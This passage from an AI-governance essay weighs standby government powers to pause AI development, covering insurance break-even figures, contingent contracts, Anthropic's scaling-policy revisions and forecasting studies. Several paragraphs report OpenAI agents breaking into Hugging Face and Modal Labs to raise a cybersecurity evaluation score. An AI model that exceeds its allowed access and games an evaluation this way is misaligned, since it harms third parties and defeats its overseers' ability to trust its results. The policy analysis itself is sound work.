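By this standard, the example's $2 billion a year is trivial, since one per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion. The example's *L* is modest too. At $10 million a life, $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths, not far above the seven million or more that Jones gives for Covid-19. The deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would come to about $3,400 trillion. With a loss that large, the break-even point in the starting case would be about 0.012%, and the optimist at 0.1% would easily accept.

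However, Jones treats the cost of safety as money that people can no longer spend on other things. That suits safety research, which can be wasted but can't easily be used against anyone. His model has no counterpart to *mH*, which may be larger than the monetary cost when the money buys the means to shut down an industry. His results are good evidence that the budget shouldn't be the obstacle, but they don't show whether an optimist should trust the people who could order a shutdown.

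### Why disagreement can help

So far each person has decided alone. In practice the camps would have to bargain, and their disagreement about *p* can make that easier.

Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* describes a device for such cases, a contract whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. A builder promises to finish an extension in two months and the customer doubts it, so they agree on a 5% bonus if he finishes on time and a 5% penalty if he doesn't. If the fee is $100,000, the builder is 90% sure of finishing on time, and the customer thinks the chance is 30%, then the builder expects to gain $4,000 from the clause and the customer expects to gain $2,000. Both can therefore sign, even though their estimates can't both be right. Lawrence Susskind of MIT, whose book the article draws on, says such contracts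 let people "live with" their differences.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, applies the idea to AI. A developer making an if-then commitment agrees to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls this an "appealing compromise" because people who think the capability is imminent expect serious protections soon, while people who think it is remote expect to do little more than run some tests.

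Dormant enforcement capacity has the same structure, but the optimist gets a weaker deal than the builder. The builder collects a bonus if he is right, whereas an optimist who is right, with no emergency, has only lost less than they might have. To make it a proper bet, the pessimists would have to offer something in return, most obviously a promise not to press for restrictions before the trigger. In the starting case, the optimist at 0.1% is 32 short of accepting. The bargain would make up that difference if it reduced the chance of a needless halt costing 2,000 by just 1.6 percentage points. Optimists have some reason to value such a promise, because a data-centre moratorium bill is already before Congress.

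It isn't clear that anybody could make the promise. MIRI would be unlikely to stop calling for a global halt just because a standby version existed. Nobody can sign on behalf of everyone who fears AI, and a legislature can't stop a later one from changing the terms.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The two camps could also agree without betting against each other. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that people in legal disputes often settle on a result and a narrow explanation for it while disagreeing about the underlying principle. For example, two judges can uphold the same ruling while rejecting each other's reasons.

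Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought this idea into AI policy with *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were writing about a different dispute, between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about far more advanced systems. They thought such agreements suited urgent practical problems where people can't expect to settle the deeper disagreement soon. Their examples include rules for military AI, on which activists and lawyers with short-term and long-term concerns had worked together for years.

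MIRI appeals in this way to people who fear terrorism or geopolitical instability more than extinction. One person could support inspections of large data centres because they fear bioweapons, and another could support the same inspections because they fear rogue AI.

The difficulty is agreeing on the trigger. Someone worried about bioweapons would want to act when a model can help a novice make one, while someone worried about rogue AI would want to act when a model can copy itself and evade its makers. If the law includes both conditions, there are more ways to trigger a halt, rightly or wrongly. A broader coalition may therefore raise *m* even as it makes the capacity politically possible.

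Stix and Maas acknowledge related weaknesses. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break when conditions change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is also a stopgap, and signing early may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. They warn most sharply about agreements on vague principles. People can endorse "responsible AI development" while meaning different things by it, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests is a concrete policy. The idea that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology is closer to a vague principle than to a policy. An agreement on dormant capacity would need to specify which official can stop which activity, on what evidence and for how long.

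They also admit that they assume AI issues are urgent, which is much of what optimists dispute. The best answer is that the capacity takes years to build, so starting can be urgent even if no emergency is near.

### When the trigger is vague

The builder's contract works because everyone can tell whether the date has passed. In an essay for TIME, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose members would halt potentially unsafe training once "we get too close to loss of control". Some pessimists think we are already that close, and some optimists think we never will be. Both could sign the treaty and later discover that they had never agreed on what would trigger a halt.

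Karnofsky's example is much more specific. His tripwire is an AI that gives a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Evaluators can't test this directly, because that would involve releasing the weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as laboratory work with a harmless pathogen or written questions about biology. Karnofsky accepts that they will probably never be able to completely rule out that a model has crossed the tripwire.

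Anthropic tried to use such thresholds in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels in advance and attached stronger safeguards to each. When the company rewrote the policy, it reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

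Despite the doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards, at what it considered a reasonable cost. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case. Uncertainty would weaken the case for using an off switch in the same way. A company can add filters when it isn't sure, but a government that halts an industry at a cost of $2 trillion needs much better evidence, or at least an agreed rule about who bears the burden of proof.

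### When one side controls the trigger

The same policy shows what can happen when an interested party decides whether the condition holds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This incentive was among Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy. The new version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

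The old policy had a level for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new policy also replaced this level and the one above it with a single threshold, at which AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July Anthropic had revised the policy again, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would break. They also note that it kept its existing protections. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciated the honesty, but thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments it found reasonable.

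These were one company's voluntary rules. A law would be harder to rewrite, but the incentive would remain. If developers judge whether the trigger has been met, they will tend to find that it hasn't, which lowers *e*. Regulators who fear AI or want power over the industry are tempted to find that it has, which raises *m*. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard warns in the Program on Negotiation article that the other party to a contingent contract may know something you don't. In AI, the developer usually knows more, so a trigger that relies on the developer's own tests gives pessimists little protection.

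Dividing control among several bodies can help only if the voting rule guards against both errors. The three-signature rule in *d/acc* does little to lower *m* because any one body can start a needless pause.

### Does anyone know what *p* is?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any probability into the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

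A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

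A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every danger less likely than that. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A private company may act on a forecaster's hunch, but a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. Under the rule, a large enough *L* justifies building at any *p* above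 zero.

Applying the rule requires only a judgement about whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, not an exact probability. A wide range of estimates would be enough if it all lay on one side, but the tournament's range probably doesn't lie on one side. Its questions were about extinction by 2100, and the example is about a lesser emergency within ten years, so the figures don't transfer directly. But a spread from almost nothing to 12% would straddle every break-even point in the table.

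A reader of the essay asked in the comments how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked whether policies that should help even when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a halt. It applies less to a standby power that restricts nobody until its trigger is met, and more to the parts of the capacity that would restrict people from the start.

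The Pascal comparison also applies to optimists who set *H* very high, because permanent tyranny, like extinction, is a loss large enough to dominate any calculation. The chance of wrongful use is also largely a guess, although governments' past use of emergency powers provides some evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper disagreement may be about *e*. They say that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that restricting access to powerful AI could make catastrophes more likely. If they are right about a particular restriction, *e* is negative for that part of the capacity, and a higher *p* makes it worse value. A pessimist therefore can't answer this objection by defending a high probability of disaster.

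### Two tests without probabilities

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead recommends that policymakers prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. It also recommends policies that people with very different values can accept, and advises against restrictions that some of those people could reasonably reject.

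The main change under these tests is that a government has to defend each part of the capacity separately. In the insurance calculation, a very large *eL* can justify almost any measure, including ones that would be harmful on their own.

Much of the information-gathering is worthwhile under either view of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend early warning systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. They expect these measures to help however AI turns out, and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI risk can support them. The case for surveillance of data centres is weaker. They think it becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and would need increasingly harsh enforcement to keep working.

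Emergency powers could pass the acceptability test if they are narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention with approval the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. A circuit breaker suspends trading if prices move by more than a set amount. It is a small dormant enforcement capacity, and few traders consider it tyrannical, presumably because the threshold is a published number and the pause is short. AI has no such threshold yet. A power to halt training "if AI becomes too dangerous" would fail the test because its use would depend on the beliefs that reasonable people dispute.

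A permanent limit on open-weight models fails both tests. It would immediately burden people who don't accept the reason for it, and on the normal-technology view it would do harm by concentrating the market. Chips that need a weekly signature are harder to classify. They would burden developers little as long as the signatures arrived, but if AI is a normal technology, the world would have installed a way to stop its computers without any benefit.

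The tests also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They favour promoting competition and open releases, but they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so it isn't a robust policy by their own definition. They recommend pursuing it cautiously, while policymakers "improve their readiness to change course" if AI develops differently. They don't say what that readiness would consist of, and counting this as support for an off switch would overstate their position. But a government with no legal power, inspectors or plan would find it hard to change course quickly, and it couldn't recall models that developers had already released.

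A capacity that passed both tests would be smaller and would probably avert less of the loss. Suppose it has the lower standing cost of 4 and a 0.1% chance of wrongful use, but *e* is only 3%. The break-even point is then 0.6%, slightly worse than in the starting case. The optimist at 0.1% expects to lose 5, or half a billion dollars a year, which may be small enough to accept for the sake of agreement. The pessimist at 10% expects to gain 94, compared with 760 in the starting case, and may feel that reaching agreement meant giving up most of the protection.

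## What optimists and pessimists have already agreed to

Some optimists and pessimists have tried to write down a position that both can accept. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini met at a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted an essay on what they shared, then revised it with Larsen, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on 12 November 2025.

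The six define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that its arrival in that time would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. The six disagree about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

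### The shared policies

The six want governments to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to test models during training as well as at the end, a fairly intrusive arrangement for two optimists to endorse. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers.

Optimists and pessimists want governments to hire people who can track the industry, evaluate models (especially where national security is at stake) and coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.

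Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They therefore agree that today's systems should have no autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. *AI 2027* adds that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe, but that this is a long way off.

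The last point concerns AI companies' plans to automate their own research. The pessimists expect this to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent it. Yet both sides agree, in the way Sunstein described, that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it.

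Nearly all of this is information-gathering. None of the essay's eleven points would give a government the power to restrict or halt development. The six don't specify what should happen if a model fails its audit, or what a government should do if it discovers a secret intelligence explosion. They come closest when they write that governments can help by "reacting appropriately to new developments". The rule about critical systems restricts the use of AI but not its development, and they don't say who would enforce it.

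The six can hardly have overlooked emergency powers, because Larsen had proposed them two years earlier. Perhaps they couldn't agree on including them, or perhaps such powers seemed out of place in an essay about the next few years, since none of the six thought strong AGI was likely before 2029.

### Forecasts that 2026 has overtaken

The pessimists shared that last expectation "only barely". When the two camps wrote their essay, the pessimists' median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Each date was two to four years later than the same person's estimate when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025.

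The delay seemed real at first. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's timelines had shortened only slightly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The November forecast then put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Nobody has refuted the joint forecast, since 2029 is still more than two years away, but the six probably couldn't all sign it today.

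Another shared forecast has already failed. The six expected that AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. By August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, Anthropic's models had worked on an open problem in AI safety by proposing and testing their own hypotheses. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This counts as independent discovery even if people chose the problem.

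The six also expected that, before strong AGI, AI would function mostly as a tool and would not operate on its own for long. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to describe that way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that they did both to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

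The evidence is less clear on the prediction that partial automation would speed up AI research, but "not dramatically". In August, IFP found that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its recent models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration. Some people would call METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic dramatic.

The policy recommendations still hold despite all this, because the six chose measures they thought sensible in any future. Leaving out the power to restrict AI is harder to defend. It made more sense when everyone involved thought it would be at least three years before that power might be needed.

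### Four kinds of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a fuller programme in April 2025, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It centres on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. They borrow the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who think rules based on predicting a technology's risks suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish before people use it. A resilient society prepares to limit the damage from whatever happens.

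They divide resilience policies into four groups:

1. **General social resilience.** Governments would protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. **The groundwork for defences and good policy.** This includes research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
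3. **Measures that help however AI develops.** Examples are early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI.
4. **Measures that help if AI is a normal technology.** Governments would promote competition and open-weight models, make AI widely available for defence, and spread authority among several regulators, which might even compete.

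Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope for consensus on them. Much of the second and third groups reappeared in the joint essay seven months later, so the hope was largely justified among these six people. The pessimists also accepted something close to the fourth group when they agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good and can strengthen defences, but they didn't endorse open-weight models or competing regulators.

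The fourth group could backfire if AI became superintelligent, so they ask policymakers to "improve their readiness to change course". Advocates of standby capacity could base much of their argument on that phrase.

They favor spreading powerful AI widely. The obvious alternative is to restrict it, so preparing for that alternative must include some means of restriction. Their idea of resilience also includes acting before harm occurs, and the shocks they want to prepare for include the theft or sudden release of a powerful model. In the joint essay, they quote their earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build their own successors. That looks like the beginning of a trigger for restriction. If they can name the evidence that would count against their view, it seems odd to have nothing ready in case it appears.

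But changing course could mean as little as a government ending subsidies for open models, giving one regulator a larger role or moving money from promoting AI to defending against it. That requires alert officials and good information, which the second and third groups already cover. Nothing in the four groups would let anyone stop a company from training a model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building powerful AI, and think most attempts to limit who can obtain it would make society less resilient. If they wanted a standby power to halt AI, they had a good opportunity to propose one in their essay with Larsen, but they didn't.

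The weaker reading is probably what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The stronger reading exposes a gap in their position, because they describe circumstances in which their framework would fail but give little guidance on what to do then. Advocates can fairly press them to fill that gap. If they did, they would probably propose something closer to a narrow emergency law that expires than to chips that need a weekly signature.

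### What moves people who disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people because they disagreed about AI risk. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online debate and video calls between 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the project found through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

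The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes may not have come from argument. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. So some pessimists become less worried when they think somebody is preparing.

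The concerned group and the skeptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

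The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

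This is fairly encouraging for dormant capacity, because a trigger doesn't have to turn optimists into pessimists. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an informative question for a skeptic who starts at 1%. The skeptic's estimate rises to about 3.4% if the warning sign appears and falls to about 0.4% if it doesn't. An estimate of 3.4% is still far from the concerned group's 20%, but it could take the skeptic past the break-even point in the insurance calculation.

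One skeptic went further and saw no reason for policy to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance. This is the insurance argument in its simplest form, but it is only one person's opinion, and 1% is about eight times the skeptics' final median for existential catastrophe.

Since then, forecasters have come to expect more from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale for technologies. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The scale measures importance, not danger, which could be large or small at any level. Eight is the level of electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare with AI, so the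 two groups have moved closer together and their answers still fit the normal-technology view.

The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of demonstration the skeptics had asked for, although the agents weren't trying to replicate themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

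### A case that doesn't mention taking sides

Officials may not care which camp is right about superintelligence. Egan, Michaels and Withers argue for preparation on national security grounds in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security. They accept the Trump administration's aim of leading the world in AI and reject "blunt, ill-targeted" regulation. They worry that a disaster would provoke a backlash and set the American AI industry back for decades, as they think Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Optimists therefore have a selfish reason to prepare, because a government with a plan is less likely to panic.

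They want the government to build the capacity to know what AI can do, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. Most of their nine recommendations concern information and coordination, but two involve something close to a standby power.

First, officials should prepare a plan to require information-sharing and testing if voluntary arrangements fail. Developers of systems with dangerous military or criminal uses would then have to show that their safeguards were adequate before release. The plan would take effect on evidence that companies had stopped cooperating, which should be much easier to establish than that superintelligence is approaching.

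Second, an interagency group should write playbooks that match each AI risk to the legal powers the government could use against it. Somebody would have to keep the playbooks up to date. The government's main plan for cyber incidents went eight years without a substantial revision.

Egan and colleagues also give a partial answer to MIRI's question about which powers a president already has. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency can use more than 130 other legal powers, most of which are dormant until then. But the ones that look most relevant to AI fit it badly:

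- Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 65 of the 71 emergencies since 1976, but the threat has to come at least substantially from abroad.
- The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from industry. Its main powers had lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November.
- The federal cybersecurity agency can issue emergency orders that take effect within days. In 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable piece of software. It can't give such orders to a private AI company running its own systems.

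None of these clearly allows a president to stop an American company from training a model in its own data centre. Congress can legislate quickly in a crisis, as it did when it negotiated and passed its main Covid-19 relief act in little more than a week. But Egan and colleagues propose a power to delay a dangerous release, not to halt training. An optimist may find that easier to accept, while a pessimist may find it inadequate if the danger arises inside the company.

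### Agreement since the joint essay

In 2026 more people endorsed the general idea of building capacity first. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulation for now while they build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

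OpenAI backed the call by frontier lab employees for the ability to pace AI progress. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a company statement that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace its progress. This is significant support from a company that builds the technology, but it commits OpenAI to very little, because a company can endorse tools for slowing down later without giving up anything today.

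IFP tried to make the request more specific by proposing to identify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers or making AI safer. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help optimists and pessimists compromise, because they disagree partly about whether AI will ever reach those thresholds.

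Its 23 preparatory measures are supposed to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never materialises, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, about 4% of the $2 billion a year in the insurance example, and a data centre for testing verification methods. An optimist might accept both. But IFP also wants tighter export controls on chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

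The pessimists who signed the joint essay have gone well beyond it. In July they called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under their plan, the United States and China would make a verified deal, and each could use kill switches to destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan also involves publishing how companies train their most advanced models. MIRI wants to protect algorithmic secrets, so pessimists disagree among themselves about how much to publish.

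AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* added four options in August for the United States alone: a temporary pause, limits on the share of computing power that companies spend on improving their models, a cap on the AI they may use for research, and a maximum level of risk. Under the cap, for example, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI can't rapidly improve itself, this rule should make little difference, so the group thinks optimists who doubt an intelligence explosion may accept it. If it can, the rule would slow progress most when it was fastest. That is a clever way to avoid arguing over a trigger, but the rule would apply from the first day, and auditors would have to examine how companies used their own models.

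The table compares these positions with the parts of an enforcement capacity. For Narayanan and Kapoor, "silent" means they took no position in the joint essay or their resilience proposals.

| Part | Narayanan and Kapoor | MIRI and the AI Futures Project | Egan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and tests of model capabilities | Support, with independent audits | Support | Support, with compulsory measures in reserve |
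| Records of chip shipments | Silent on records; oppose export controls | MIRI supports | No recommendation |
| Data-centre inspections | Doubtful, as training gets cheaper | Support | No recommendation |
| Emergency legal powers | Silent, beyond "readiness to change course" | Support | Support planning how to use existing powers and identifying gaps |
| Deciding body | Support expert officials; prefer several regulators | Support, but have not settled who should decide | Support an interagency group to prepare options |
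| Cutting off data centres or closing chip factories | Silent | MIRI supports having the option | No recommendation |
| Operating licence or soft pause | Silent on chips; oppose licences to build powerful AI | AI Futures Project supports kill switches under a US–China deal; MIRI lists self-limiting chips as an option | No recommendation |
| Security for model weights | Silent | MIRI supports | No recommendation |
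| Limits on open release | Oppose | MIRI supports | No recommendation, but warn that recalling released weights is virtually impossible |

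## The normal-technology objection

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they distrust special government powers over AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admired their work but thought they had underestimated the danger.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the original normal-technology essay as among the wisest things written about AI. He accepted that the economy so far supported its view, since growth was average and unemployment was under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he asked what would happen if that view was wrong. The first country whose AI began to improve itself might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on AI starting to improve itself by 2028.

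Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. He can understand a government that treats it as normal and lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treats it as abnormal and stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal, partly because models acquire risky abilities that even their makers don't foresee.

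In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Thompson never specifies the restrictions he has in mind, so they argue against the ones they think enforcement would need. Their reply is almost entirely about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Pessimists mainly fear an AI that escapes its makers' control, and some of the reply doesn't apply to that case.

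### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor rank government interventions by how extraordinary they are. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of a predicted harm that nobody has demonstrated. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, as when a government blocks a company's product because a criminal might misuse it, or if it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. One of these features can be enough to make an intervention extraordinary, and the more of them it has, the better the justification it needs.

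They put voluntary testing before release low on the scale. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, though their 2025 essay listed such controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They worry most about a government deciding which models anyone may release.

Preparing a restriction in advance can move it down this scale. A presidential decree that halted all AI training because of a forecast would have all three marks. Suppose instead that Congress had passed a law, after ordinary hearings, that let a regulator stop a company's training for 60 days if its AI had broken out and attacked other people's computers. OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they broke into Hugging Face. If the regulator issued such an order, the harm would be plain to see, the burden would fall mainly on the company responsible, and elected legislators would have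 approved the power. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the order would hardly be extraordinary.

The soft pause does much worse. It would cut off most of the world's industrial computing because of what one developer's system had done or might do, and any one of three international bodies could start it without asking a legislature. An optimist who applied the three marks would therefore accept only dormant capacity that has a narrow target and a trigger based on harm that has already happened. Pessimists fear that this sort of trigger will come too late.

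### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These limits were at least partly enforceable because it is very hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. Some people still hope to copy this approach for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raised the possibility that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for AI within two or three years.

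Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium. The main techniques are well known, and a determined state can match the best models within months. Advocates of an off switch would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck. That is fair for training the largest models, but less convincing for keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, because a model trained in a huge data centre can later spread to people without one.

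From this they predict that restrictions would grow. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and would need a licensing system to decide what companies could release. Before long it might control what researchers could publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates to say where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or prevent researchers from moving between countries. If nobody can answer, Narayanan and Kapoor think it reasonable to expect the demands to keep rising as AI improves. MIRI's list of measures that could support a halt already includes tracking key researchers.

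They also expect the same demands to return with each new technology. Governments had to build the nuclear regime only once, but AI won't be the last digital technology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, so powers created for one risk could permanently expand what the state controls. An earlier example came after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet.

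The history they cite is mixed, though. Congress narrowed Feinstein's bill before passing it, and the US government eventually dropped most of its restrictions on encryption. But the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance. The record for 2026 is mixed too. Narayanan and Kapoor see a warning in the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So far the US government has mostly left alone the models that a serious attempt at nonproliferation would have to restrict.

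Their last reason is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a society relies on keeping powerful AI scarce, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat the whole policy, and people who had prepared no other defence would suffer more. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they added that scarcity also creates weaknesses. When many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

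### How far behind are open-weight models?

Much of the case against nonproliferation depends on how far the best models are ahead of publicly available ones. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the gap is "at most a few months, not years". If they are right, restricting the best models would do very little to delay the spread of their capabilities.

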